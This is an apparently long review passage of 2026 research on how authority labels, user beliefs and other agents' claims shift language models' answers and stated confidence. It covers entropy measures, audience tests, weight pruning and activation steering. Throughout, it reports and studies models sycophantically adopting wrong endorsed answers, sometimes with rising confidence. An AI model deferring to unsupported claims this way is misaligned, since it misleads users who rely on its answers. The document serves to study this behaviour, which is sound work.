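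Ceilings also depend on how a model is asked for its confidence. Qwen2.5-7B had a ceiling in Cacioli's percentage test. When Kumaran and colleagues showed it an answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes, its ratings were spread so differently that the researchers used "Unlikely" (30–40%) for low confidence and "Likely" (60–70%) for high. Larger models can have ceilings too. In Kumaran's MMLU-Pro test, Gemma 4 31B rated 292 of 296 answers at exactly 100.

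To see how a ceiling can distort a result, take a model that gives Canberra a score of 9 out of 10 and then switches to Sydney. Its score can rise by only 1 point, but it can fall by 8. Suppose that, if the scale continued past 10, switches of this kind would raise the score by 3 points in two thirds of cases and lower it by 3 in the rest. The average change would then be

(2/3 × 3) − (1/3 × 3) = +1

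On the actual scale, the rises stop at 10, so the researcher records

(2/3 × 1) − (1/3 × 3) = −1/3

An average rise of 1 point has become a fall of a third of a point. A ceiling can also hide a label's effect. If switching after a bare claim already brings the score to 10, adding "team leader" to the claim cannot raise the score further.

The descriptions on Qu and colleagues' scale may reduce this problem, since they define a 9 as "very confident with minimal doubt". But Qu and colleagues report changes in the scores, not the starting scores, so their averages do not show how much the scores could have risen.

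### Whether the scale could detect a label's influence

An unchanged confidence score is informative only if it would have moved had the model's confidence changed. Researchers can check this by reporting starting scores and separately analysing flips that began in the middle of the scale. A score of 5, for example, can rise by 5 points or fall by 4. These results might not apply to answers the model was surer of at first, but they are much less likely to be explained by a ceiling.

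Another test of the confidence scale is to give the model new information. A passage that clearly supports the model's answer should raise the score, and one that contradicts the answer should lower it. Qu and colleagues' experiment with six unsure peers shows that the score can fall sharply.

The closest test of whether confidence rises gave a less clear result. When models were initially correct, their average confidence score fell about half a point less with five labelled peers agreeing with them than with one, but it still did not rise above its starting level. This could be because scores started near the top of the scale, or because models generally give lower scores when asked again. Llama's and Mistral's averages did rise in some other conditions, so at least some scores had room to rise.

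The size of the experiment matters as well. If the difference between scores with and without a label has a standard deviation of s across n questions, the smallest average difference that a study has a good chance of detecting is about

2.8 × s / √n

The largest pooled label effect on confidence in Qu and colleagues' first experiment was 0.14 points. If s were 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level would require about 900 questions. Their experiments had many more cases than that, so a shortage of data is not the main concern, but more data would not remove a ceiling.

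Cacioli's seven-model study applies a quick screen that uses only the ratings and whether each answer was right. Ratings fail if they take fewer than three values, if more than 95% fall on one side of the halfway point, or if nearly all wrong answers receive high confidence. All seven models failed. The screen is too coarse to determine whether ratings can show a label's effect, because ratings that move between 60% and 90% would all count as high and fail, even though a label could visibly change them. Ratings can also separate right answers from wrong ones well and still miss small changes. The retrained Gemma 3 4B rated almost every answer at either 5% or 95%, so its stated confidence in an answer would change only if a label moved it all the way from one value to the other.

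## Studies in which confidence rose, fell or stayed the same

In January 2026, Mammen and colleagues reported that endorsements from high-ranking people cause "increased confidence in wrong answers". Five months later, Qu, Fu and Hu found that confidence need not rise. The findings seem to conflict, but the two studies measured confidence differently. Other experiments suggest that the result also depends on how sure a model is at the start and whether it can check the claim.

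### Entropy at four levels of expertise

Mammen and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters on four multiple-choice datasets: AQuA-RAT (algebra), LEXam (law exams), and MedMCQA and MedQA (medical exams). Each field had endorsers at four levels of expertise. The medical endorsers were a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident and a board-certified physician. The algebra endorsers ranged from a high-school student to a professor, and the legal endorsers from an undergraduate to a senior legal counsel.

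Each question appeared in nine prompts. One had no endorsement and served as the baseline. In the other eight, each of four endorsers backed the correct answer once and a wrong answer once. The researchers read the probabilities of the option letters directly, so even the four models trained to reason answered without writing out any reasoning. They subtracted the baseline accuracy and entropy from the values with an endorsement, so a negative entropy change means higher confidence.

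DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, answered 54.3% of the MedQA questions correctly at baseline. The table shows what happened when someone endorsed a wrong answer.

| Endorser of the wrong answer | Change in accuracy | Answers the same as at baseline | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year student | −0.019 | 80.0% | +0.131 |
| Third-year student | −0.033 | 79.7% | +0.110 |
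| Chief resident | −0.093 | 75.8% | +0.109 |
| Board-certified physician | −0.356 | 38.6% | −0.261 |

Only the physician made the model more confident by this measure. The other three endorsers lowered both its accuracy and its confidence. Of the 36 points of accuracy lost, 26 came when the endorser changed from a chief resident to a physician, although a chief resident is already a qualified doctor.

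One would expect entropy to rise and then fall as an opposing endorsement gets stronger. In the earlier example, a model gives Canberra 70% and the three other cities 10% each. An endorsement that triples Sydney's weight leaves Canberra ahead but spreads the probabilities out, raising entropy from 0.94 to 1.08 nats. One that multiplies Sydney's weight by 50 changes the answer to Sydney and concentrates the probability there, lowering entropy to 0.53 nats.

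The same physician had a larger effect on entropy when endorsing the correct answer. DeepSeek's accuracy rose by 38.1 points and its entropy fell by 0.621, more than twice the fall when the physician endorsed a wrong answer. This is probably because the model already favoured the correct answer more often than the wrong one.

Endorsements from beginners sometimes counted against an answer. When a first-year student endorsed the correct option, accuracy fell by 12.7 points in DeepSeek, 8.3 in Gemma-2-9B and 9.2 in Gemma-3-12B. (The paper's text describes DeepSeek's change as "near zero", which does not match its table.)

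### Falling accuracy without falling entropy

Wrong answers endorsed by the chief resident had a similar effect on two other reasoning models. On MedQA, Phi-4-Reasoning lost 9.7 points of accuracy while its entropy rose by 0.046, and Olmo-3.1-32B-Think lost 18.1 points while its entropy rose by 0.087. Endorsements from a professor, the highest rank, did not always lower entropy either. When a professor endorsed wrong answers to algebra questions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost 8.7 points of accuracy and its entropy rose by 0.524.

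All these figures compare an endorsement with no endorsement. Comparing two endorsers of wrong answers comes closer to measuring the effect of the label. The next table gives the changes from baseline on MedQA for a first-year student, a chief resident and a physician.

| Model | Change in accuracy | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Think | −0.074 → −0.181 → −0.185 | +0.106 → +0.087 → −0.379 |
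| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | +0.220 → +0.099 → −0.174 | +0.380 → +0.362 → −0.089 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | −0.019 → −0.093 → −0.356 | +0.131 → +0.109 → −0.261 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.042 → +0.031 → −0.045 | −0.418 → −0.395 → −0.586 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | +0.181 → +0.094 → −0.063 | −0.344 → −0.335 → −0.390 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.024 → −0.038 → −0.225 | −0.018 → +0.026 → −0.031 |

All six models had lower entropy when the endorser was a physician than when it was a first-year student. The difference was 0.39 to 0.49 in the three reasoning models, 0.17 in Llama, 0.05 in Qwen-2.5 and 0.01 in Gemma. Llama's entropy had already fallen by 0.418 with the student, so most of its 0.586 fall with the physician has little to do with rank. Gemma's accuracy fell by 22.5 points with the physician, but its entropy barely changed.

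Accuracy and entropy can also change by very different amounts. When the label changed from chief resident to physician, Olmo-3.1-32B-Think's accuracy barely changed, but its entropy went from above the baseline to well below it. On MedMCQA, Olmo-3.1-32B, the version not trained to reason, lost 8.4 points of accuracy with a first-year student and 26.3 with a physician, but its entropy fell slightly less with the physician (0.250, compared with 0.268).

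Some of the baselines are also doubtful. With no endorsement, Qwen3-4B-Thinking got 25.7% of the MedQA questions right, about what guessing among four options would give. A first-year student's wrong endorsement raised its accuracy by 22 points, to about 48%. Guessing among the three options the student didn't choose would give only about 33%, so adding the endorsement probably changed how the model handled the question format. Its baseline entropy may therefore be a poor measure of how sure it was of an answer.

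### Confidence in wrong answers

The entropy figures are averages over all the questions, including those where the model kept a correct answer or was wrong from the start, so they do not directly measure confidence in the wrong answers that an endorsement produced.

The claim that DeepSeek became more confident in wrong answers after the physician's endorsement is still well supported. After the endorsement, 81.3% of its answers were wrong. If the other 18.7% had accounted for the whole average fall in entropy of 0.261, their entropy would have had to drop by about 1.4 on average, which is the measure's whole range if it is in nats and 70% of the range if it is in bits. At least some of the fall almost certainly came from questions the model got wrong, though it may have had many of those wrong before the endorsement.

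The evidence for the claim is much weaker for other models and endorsers. The average change for several models is in the opposite direction with the chief resident, and Gemma's change with the physician is close to zero.

Three of Qu, Fu and Hu's four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) were also among the 11. Gemma's confidence changed little in either study. Mistral's entropy on MedQA fell by 0.026 when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer and by 0.225 when a chief resident did, which would mean its confidence rose, but its stated confidence fell in most of Qu, Fu and Hu's conditions. The studies also used different questions and prompts, but Mistral's results are a reason not to treat entropy and stated confidence as interchangeable.

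### Claims received while guessing

Stated confidence can also rise sharply, as it did in Liu's (2026) experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The paper, *The Civilization Framework*, mainly proposes a way for different people's AI agents to communicate, and the experiment tested how an agent handles a claim from someone else's agent. The claim had no rank or title attached, so the result is evidence about supplied answers in general.

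The model answered 53 factual questions that it could rarely answer from memory, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. In some trials it could search the web, open pages and run code. In others it could only search, and was told to search no more than three times. Each combination of tools and claim had about 212 trials. The table shows accuracy, the share of answers that adopted the wrong claim, and average confidence.

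| Claim from another agent | Search only: accuracy, adoption, confidence | All tools: accuracy, adoption, confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5%, –, 45.5 | 97.6%, –, 91.3 |
| Wrong, before the model answers | 34.0%, 54.2%, 69.2 | 95.3%, 4.2%, 90.9 |
| Wrong, marked as unverified | 33.5%, 49.5%, 63.6 | 98.6%, 1.4%, 92.1 |
| Wrong, after the model's own answer | 37.8%, 31.6%, 63.4 | 98.1%, 1.4%, 95.1 |
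| Correct, before the model answers | 99.5%, –, 77.2 | Not tested |

With search only, a wrong claim raised average confidence by almost 24 points while accuracy hardly changed. With all the tools, the model nearly always found the right answer, and its confidence stayed about the same when it was given the claim. Average confidence was only 8 points higher after a correct claim than after a wrong one, although accuracy was 99.5% compared with 34.0%. The model's confidence therefore depended much more on whether it had received an answer than on whether that answer was right.

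As the log-odds calculation implies, a model that starts out guessing is more likely to gain confidence from a claim than one whose confidence starts above 90. Tools also matter, because a model can use them to check a claim and may then reject it.

The row for claims marked as unverified comes closest to showing the effect of a label. In these trials, a note described the source as an external agent and told the model to treat the claim as a hypothesis. Confidence was 5.6 points lower and adoption was 4.7 points lower than when the same wrong claim appeared without the note. The note also made the prompt longer, so these differences may not come entirely from what it said about the source.

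Liu planned from the start to treat the confidence results as exploratory. The other results became exploratory too, because the model exceeded its tool-call limit in 15.5% of trials and the study plan allowed less than 5%. The confidence averages include answers that rejected the claim, so they do not measure how sure the model was when it adopted a claim.

### Source prestige and starting uncertainty

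Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, varied a source's standing separately from the quality of its evidence. Four models rated their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Each model then received its own rating and reasoning, with a counterclaim it had generated earlier. The prompt attributed the counterclaim to an anonymous Reddit user, a dietitian, a professor of epidemiology at Johns Hopkins University or the World Health Organization (WHO). The evidence ranged from a pilot study of 24 people with no control group to a randomised trial of 8,200.

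On clearly false claims, such as one that 5G signals damage DNA, all four models' opinions moved further towards the counterclaim as the source's prestige rose. They moved by one to two points on average when the source was the WHO.

As the source's standing rose, agreement fell on reasonable claims stated in absolute language, such as one that walking more than 7,500 steps a day has no further benefit. The fall reached three points in Llama-3.3-70B. The paper's appendix calls this a "backfire", but a model that agreed at first and now agrees less has moved towards the counterclaim. The main analysis corrects for the model's starting position and counts these changes as persuasion.

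When the evidence was weak, the two higher-ranked sources moved GPT-4o further than the two lower-ranked ones in about 75% of comparisons. They moved Llama further in only about 34%, often because the Reddit user or the dietitian had already moved it just as far.

Qi and Lerman measured entropy over the seven ratings in the two open-weight models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Entropy mostly fell in Qwen3.5-9B, for example from 0.68 to 0.46 on blue-light glasses and from 0.65 to 0.43 on ice baths. In Llama, it rose from near zero to between 0.18 and 0.34 after the counterclaim for claims about genetically modified food, the ketogenic diet and ice baths, but fell from 0.56 to 0.33 for a claim about stretching.

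The models' starting uncertainty could explain much of this pattern, because entropy near zero can rise but barely fall, while high entropy has plenty of room to fall. In the ice bath example, the two models' entropies started far apart and ended much closer together.

These figures average over all 16 combinations of source and evidence, so they show how a challenge affects entropy, not how prestige does. The size of the entropy change was only weakly correlated with how easily a model changed its rating (0.12 in Qwen and 0.19 in Llama), accounting for less than 4% of the variation in either model. Rank correlations, which depend less on extreme values, were 0.33 in Qwen and 0.26 in Llama. These correlations could change with a different set of topics, since there were only 12 claims, with one counterclaim per model for each.

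### Advice with a stated accuracy

In 2025 experiments on changes of mind, Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, told models how accurate an adviser was, from 50% to 100%. These figures indicated how much weight the advice deserved, which a job title leaves unclear. The researchers described the adviser as another language model, but it did not exist, so they could choose both its answer and its accuracy.

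In the test on city latitudes, Gemma 3 12B received advice that agreed with its first answer, opposed it, or had the answer blanked out. The prompt either showed the model's first answer or hid it.

Compared with blank advice, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence in its first answer by 48 percentage points on average, and agreeing advice raised it by 9. Because there were only two options, opposing advice raised Gemma's confidence in the adviser's answer by the same 48 points. Gemma gave too much weight mainly to opposing advice, which moved its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would, compared with 1.1 times for agreeing advice. GPT-4o also gave too much weight to opposing advice.

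Showing the model its own first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 21 points on average, although this gave it no new information. After opposing advice, the model switched answers 85.0% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model. The model then switched 31.3% of the time when that answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible.

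Simple copying does not explain why models stuck with their own answers. In a test with very easy questions about even numbers, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one. The model abandoned the planted answers 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own.

Letting a model see its first answer could help explain why Qu, Fu and Hu did not find the rise that Mammen and colleagues did. Qu, Fu and Hu kept the first reply in the conversation, while Mammen and colleagues used a separate prompt for each endorsement. In the earlier two-option example, an endorsement of Sydney from a source with 90% accuracy moved a model from 80% confidence in Canberra to 69% confidence in Sydney. If seeing its own answer had first raised the model's confidence in Canberra to 88%, the same endorsement would have left it only 55% confident in Sydney. Nobody has tested this explanation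 by showing the first answer in some trials and hiding it in others while keeping the authority labels the same.

This experiment also had a ceiling effect. When the first answer was visible and the advice agreed with it, most confidence values were above 90%, and the advice had almost no measurable effect (a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.17 when the first answer was hidden).

### Labels that left judgments almost unchanged

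Confidence may also stay the same because a label has little effect on the model. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people and three language models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to judge the reasoning in comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. The instructions attributed the comments to a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or gave no source. People and models rated each comment's logical accuracy and their own confidence from 1 to 5.

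The models' ratings barely depended on the label. For comments with fallacies, the average rating rose from 2.72 with no source to 2.83 with the human label in GPT-5.2, from 2.33 to 2.41 in Gemini and from 2.20 to 2.22 in Claude. For sound comments, all three models gave ratings 0.2 to 0.3 lower with the AI label than with no source. The label had a small but statistically significant overall effect, though no difference between individual labels was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

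Confidence hardly changed, averaging between 4.0 and 4.7 in every condition. The only significant differences were in Gemini's confidence ratings for sound comments, which averaged 4.71 when the comments had no source or were attributed to an AI, and 4.50 when they were attributed to a human with AI assistance.

The judgments hardly changed, so this result is not evidence that a label can change an answer without changing confidence. The task was also different, because the model judged the reasoning in a comment instead of deciding whether to adopt an endorsed answer, and the labels described who wrote the comment, not the author's rank. A model can judge reasoning from the text alone, so the author's identity may have been irrelevant.

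The human participants came closer to Qu, Fu and Hu's pattern. On a five-point scale, their average rating of comments with fallacies was 2.40 with no source, 3.35 with a human author and 3.37 with a human who had AI assistance. Their confidence in these ratings was almost the same in all three conditions, at 3.82, 3.79 and 3.89. Each participant saw only one kind of label, so these are differences between groups and not changes of mind. They still show that a source label can shift judgments by almost a point without a matching shift in confidence.

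### The results side by side

In the table, "rose" always means higher confidence, and therefore lower entropy. The comparison column gives the condition against which each study measured the change.

| Study | Label or source | Confidence measure | Comparison | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammen and colleagues, DeepSeek on MedQA | Physician endorsing a wrong answer | Entropy, all questions | No endorsement | Rose |
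| Mammen and colleagues, DeepSeek on MedQA | Student or chief resident endorsing a wrong answer | Entropy, all questions | No endorsement | Fell |
| Liu, search only | Unranked agent making a wrong claim | Stated, 0 to 100 | No claim | Rose |
| Liu, all tools | Unranked agent making a wrong claim | Stated, 0 to 100 | No claim | Level |
| Qi and Lerman | Reddit user to WHO, averaged | Entropy over seven ratings | Before the counterclaim | Mostly rose in Qwen, mixed in Llama |
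| Kumaran and colleagues | Opposing adviser with stated accuracy | Probability of the first answer | Blank advice | Fell |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Agreeing adviser with stated accuracy | Probability of the first answer | Blank advice | Rose slightly |
| Nahar and colleagues | Human, AI or mixed authorship | Stated, 1 to 5 | No source | Level |
| Qu, Fu and Hu | Team leader and similar roles | Stated, 1 to 10 | The model's first answer | Fell slightly in most conditions |
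| Hu and Qu | Senior authority | Endorsed-option probability | Before the endorsement | Rose in four models, fell in two |

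## Whether the model treats the label as evidence or merely complies

A model's confidence after it changes its answer does not show why it changed. An ideal reasoner may switch to the endorsed option and be less confident than before, while a model that merely complies may report the same confidence as before. Other experiments therefore vary the source's reliability, who will see the answer and the model's initial confidence, or they intervene on the network itself.

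### What each explanation predicts

If the model treats the label as evidence, an endorsement of Sydney raises its estimate of the probability that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It should then change its answer more often when the source is more reliable, and who reads the answer should make no difference. If the model complies to please someone, it should change its answer less often when that person cannot see it. It should also respond when the person only wishes the answer were Sydney, even though a wish is not evidence about the capital.

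A learned shortcut doesn't fit neatly into either category, treating the label as evidence or merely complying. Training may teach a model to copy the answer next to words such as "expert" or "verified", because such answers were usually right in the training text. Copying regardless of the source's reliability is a form of compliance. But a model that copies more often when the source sounds more reliable will pass most tests of whether it updates on evidence, although it may never represent the copied answer as true.

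| Test | Evidential updating | Compliance to please someone | Learned shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source's stated accuracy rises | More flips | Little change | More flips, if training linked such wording to right answers |
| The source will never see the answer | Little change | Fewer flips | Little change |
| The source only hopes the option is right | Few flips | Flips | Flips, if naming the option is enough |
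| Confidence in the endorsed option | Rises | Need not rise | Could go either way |
| Other questions that depend on the answer | Replies fit the endorsed option | Replies fit the original answer | Replies fit the original answer |

A model can also do several of these things at once. In the earlier log-odds calculation, a model flips when the weight w of the endorsement exceeds its margin m for its first answer. If compliance adds a push b that has nothing to do with reliability, the model flips when

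w + b > m

Suppose a model is 80% sure of Canberra on a two-option question, so its log-odds for Canberra, m, are 1.39. A source with 60% accuracy endorses Sydney, which adds evidence w of 0.41 for Sydney. An ideal reasoner would keep Canberra because w is smaller than m. A model with a fixed bias b of 1.2 toward the endorsed answer would flip to Sydney, because w + b is 1.61. This model would still flip more often as the source's accuracy rose, so a rising flip rate shows that a model responds to accuracy but not that b is zero.

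Results are easier to interpret when the source is no better than chance, because its w is zero. Kumaran and colleagues' 2025 test of Gemma 3 12B implies a b of about 1.2 for such a source, though part of that came from asking the question twice.

### Reliable sources

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that deference to users is one case of a general tendency to revise answers in response to new information. They tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on MMLU-Pro questions that each model had answered correctly. They then added a line endorsing the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated most plausible.

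Models followed the line more often as the stated accuracy of its independent source rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. This pattern is more regular than the one Ravikiran and Vohra found in older models. Occasionally following the 20% source can make sense, because guessing on a question with ten options is right only 10% of the time.

In another test, the user backed one wrong option and an outside source, such as a university professor, backed a different one. Models that changed their answer sided with the more trustworthy source more often than with the user. A model that simply deferred to the user would have chosen the user's option more often. Models were also especially likely to follow an answer from a lookup tool, and most of them shifted nearly as much toward that answer when the user merely reported what the tool had returned.

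These results fit updating on evidence better than they fit a drive to please the user, but they do not rule out a flexible shortcut. Models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or another third party, although neither offered any reason to trust it. This is a small sign that models also give users' claims some extra weight.

### Answers that the user will never see

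Shapira and colleagues also varied the audience. They told each model either that the user would see its answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness. A line such as "I believe the answer is A" moved answers towards the wrong option by a similar amount with either audience.

Models that ignored the instructions would have produced the same null result, so the researchers added two checks. They asked the models who would receive the reply, and they set a task scored in points. In one version, a model could write RELAY, which earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, or SAFE, which always earned 0.4. The better choice depended on the audience. In other versions SAFE was always better, which would expose a model that wrote RELAY whenever the user would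 receive the reply. Shapira and colleagues report that the models understood the audience condition and used it when it affected which choice was better.

This is good evidence against the idea that these models agree only because the user can see their answers. It is weaker evidence against compliance in general, because a model that learned to agree during training might also do so in private answers. The test also does not show how models would respond to an endorsement from a professor or team leader who could not see their answers, because all the endorsements came from the user.

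Bito and colleagues found an audience effect when models voted on fruit, but the models had no facts to weigh against the social pressure.

### Wishes and claims

A user's wish gives a model no evidence about the correct answer. The appendix to Shapira and colleagues' paper includes results for users who only expressed a wish, for example by writing "I really want the answer to be" followed by an option. It covers Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which Qu, Fu and Hu also tested. Llama gave in on 57.6% of questions when users stated a belief and 57.7% when they expressed a wish. Qwen gave in on 50.6% for beliefs and 73.6% for wishes.

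These figures are hard to explain as evidential updating, but they could reflect compliance or a shortcut that copies any option the prompt singles out. A system prompt designed to discourage sycophancy cut Llama's rate to 4.3% for wishes but only to 29.5% for beliefs, so Llama can treat the two differently, even though it did not do so by default. In Qwen, the same prompt lowered the rate for wishes to 41.8% and hardly changed the rate for beliefs.

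The wishes came from users, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) includes a pair of prompts that would extend the comparison to authorities. In one, a professor who specialises in the topic says that a given option is the answer. In the other, such a professor is "really hoping" that it is. If a model changed its answer equally often for both, the professor's knowledge would be unlikely to be the reason.

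### The weight-pruning test

Models that defer more to users also tend to defer more to better sources. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 78% of cases and a credible source's in 98%, while Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's in 21% and the credible source's in 27%. The suggestion was correct in half of these cases, so Opus 5 also rejected many useful corrections. One possible reason for the pattern, as Shapira and colleagues point out, is that some models simply hold their first answers more firmly.

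They therefore tested whether the two kinds of deference use the same parts of a network. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and pruning sets some of them to zero. For each model, the researchers collected 512 examples in which it had given in to a user who offered no support. They then estimated how much less likely these responses would become without a given weight. For a weight θ, the estimate is

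−θ × ∂ℓ/∂θ

where ℓ is the negative log-probability of the response. A high value means that removing the weight should suppress the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the rest to zero. That is about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen.

None of the examples involved an outside source. If pruning also weakened responses to experts and textbooks, those responses would have to share some weights with the behaviour that pruning targeted. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds in the direction it supported, before and after pruning.

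| Claim | Llama, user | Llama, reliable source | Qwen, user | Qwen, reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts a wrong option | 5.59 → 3.63 | 6.49 → 3.88 | 16.37 → 9.42 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Asserts the correct option | 5.91 → 2.95 | 6.14 → 2.86 | 19.06 → 13.29 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| Doubts a correct answer | 3.33 → 2.97 | 4.24 → 3.68 | 14.05 → 8.53 | 22.61 → 13.43 |
| Doubts a wrong answer | 1.59 → 1.32 | 1.84 → 1.57 | 11.71 → 7.63 | 17.20 → 11.29 |

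Pruning weakened the models' responses to reliable sources about as much as their responses to users, and it weakened helpful corrections along with harmful ones. Removing 1,000 random weights similar in size and location to the pruned ones left deference to users almost unchanged. The pruned models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not lost the general ability to use context.

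When the researchers repeated the selection with only reliable-source examples, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with fresh examples. The two behaviours therefore depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

Shared weights do not show that the model estimates what is true, because a mechanism that copied whichever option the prompt asserted would also handle claims from both users and experts. The rows for doubt help distinguish these explanations, since a claim that only questions an answer gives the model no option to copy. In Llama, pruning cut the effect of assertions by 35% to 53% but the effect of doubt by only 11% to 17%, as expected if many of the pruned weights supported copying. In Qwen, the reductions were similar (25% to 42% for assertions and 34% to 41% for doubt), so copying is a less likely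 explanation there.

### Yielding with and without uncertainty

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* separates answer changes that increase with a model's uncertainty from those that do not. The researchers sampled answers to each question 100 times from six open-weight models and 50 times from GPT-5.4, and computed the entropy of the answers. They then asked the model to choose between its first answer and a new option, which was always wrong. They call switches at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and the rest "uncertainty-driven conformity".

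The table gives the percentage of answers that switched in two of the four question sets.

| Model | Economics, zero entropy | Economics, some entropy | Diagnosis, zero entropy | Diagnosis, some entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20.0 | 60.6 | 48.9 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0 | 77.2 | 24.9 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 21.9 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.6 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| Average of all seven | 10.1 | 37.6 | 29.0 | 39.6 |

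Most models switched more often when they were uncertain, but many also switched when all their sampled answers had agreed. The researchers compare the first pattern to informational influence and the second to normative influence.

The data don't fully support that comparison. A push of a fixed size flips more answers when the margin m is small, whether the push comes from evidence or from compliance, so both explanations predict more answer changes when the model is less certain.

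*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models gave in more often when their first answer was wrong, which is when they tend to be less sure. It also found that authority cues made them give in more often whether the first answer was right or wrong.

Switching at zero entropy is just as hard to interpret. In the main experiment, the prompt contained only a request to consider an alternative, with no indication that anybody favoured it, so the model had no endorsement to weigh and no stated opinion to go along with. Zero entropy also does not establish complete certainty, because an option with a 2% chance would fail to appear in 100 samples about 13% of the time, and in 50 samples about 36%.

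Only a follow-up test involved authority. On economics questions, it presented the new option as endorsed by a panel of senior economists. The endorsement raised the baseline rate of yielding in two models and the effect of uncertainty on yielding in GPT-5.4. In Olmo 3.1 32B it raised both, which is consistent with a label having two effects, one that depends on uncertainty and one that does not.

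Zhang and Chen also found that models that were confident at first differed greatly in how often they switched to the wrong answer under pressure. They measured confidence as the probability of the right answer minus that of a particular wrong one. InternLM3-8B almost never switched once this margin exceeded 0.6. Llama-3.1-8B still switched about 20% of the time at a margin of 0.8 under pressure from a single authoritative user. Qwen2.5-7B switched more than 60% of the time at margins near 1 when three other agents insisted on the wrong answer.

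Zhang and Chen take the Qwen result to mean that social pressure can override what a model knows. The model could also be updating on the sources' answers as evidence. If it assigns 99% probability to one of two options, three independent sources that all contradict it justify a switch if each is more than about 82% accurate. A single source would have to be more than 99% accurate. An experimenter therefore can't rule out updating from the model's high confidence alone, without also knowing how much reliability and independence the model assigns to the sources.

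### Source and user directions

Behaviour alone leaves these explanations tangled, so several researchers have looked at activations. Many of their experiments use a direction, the average difference in activations between two kinds of prompt. To remove a direction v of length one from an activation h, researchers compute

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

where h · v measures how far h extends along v. With α = 1, nothing is left along that direction, and everything at right angles to it stays the same.

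Kumar and Chopra removed their source, user and assistant directions in this way. The table adds three models to the Qwen3.5 results given earlier. Each cell shows the percentage-point change in agreement with a wrong source, then with a wrong user.

| Model | Source direction removed | User direction removed | Assistant direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | −69.6, −16.8 | −10.8, −41.6 | 0.0, −0.4 |
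| GPT-OSS-20B | −77.5, +8.4 | −9.4, −16.1 | +0.2, +1.6 |
| OLMo-3.1 | −64.3, −37.2 | 0.0, −33.8 | −0.7, +2.7 |
| OLMo-2 | −65.9, −46.5 | −2.3, 0.0 | −70.1, −6.5 |

In the first three models, removing the source direction cut agreement with the source by about 65 to 80 points, far more than removing the user direction did. The effects of the two directions are least separate in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did. OLMo-2 is an exception because removing the assistant direction had a similar effect.

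Gemma 4 is a different kind of exception. In a related test, Kumar and Chopra fitted an "authority direction" using pooled prompts with correct and wrong endorsements. In Gemma 4, this direction indicated whether an endorsement was present, but removing it lowered agreement with the wrong source only from 58.7% to 55.8%. In Qwen3.5, removing the equivalent direction lowered agreement from 42.7% to 5.2%.

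The source and user directions are nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both consist mostly of a shared signal that somebody has endorsed an answer, plus a small part that depends on who endorsed it. They tested the smaller part by holding the claim fixed and shifting activations along the difference between source and user prompts. In the first three models in the table, a shift from source to user removed 55% to 61% of the source-user gap in agreement, and the reverse shift increased agreement with the user.

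This is good evidence that the speaker's identity affects the answer through a signal that researchers can change. Both explanations predict such a signal, because a model has to represent who is speaking before it can trust or obey them. Adding the authority direction to prompts with no endorsement also flipped answers, in 16.1% of cases in Qwen3.5 and 58.8% in OLMo-3.1. These flips are hard to describe as updating on evidence, because the prompts contained no testimony to weigh.

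A more informative test would remove the source direction when the source is right. If the direction represents trust in evidence, removing it should reduce how much good advice helps the model as well as how much bad advice harms it. Kumar and Chopra note that they did not test this for their authority direction.

### Directions for expertise

Mammen and colleagues built their direction, an expertise steering vector, without using any endorsements. They wrote correct answers to about 30 questions in each field, some in the technical style of a professor and some in the casual style of a high-school student, without saying who was speaking. The vector was the average difference in activations between the two styles. Subtracting it while a physician endorsed wrong answers to medical questions moved accuracy back towards the level with no endorsement, and adding it made endorsements from low-ranking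 people more persuasive.

A vector derived only from style can therefore change the effect of a job title, which suggests that models connect style with job titles and do not just react to the word "physician". However, the styles also differ in formality and apparent confidence. The paper does not report a comparison with a random vector of the same size, or whether subtracting the vector makes models ignore physicians who are right.

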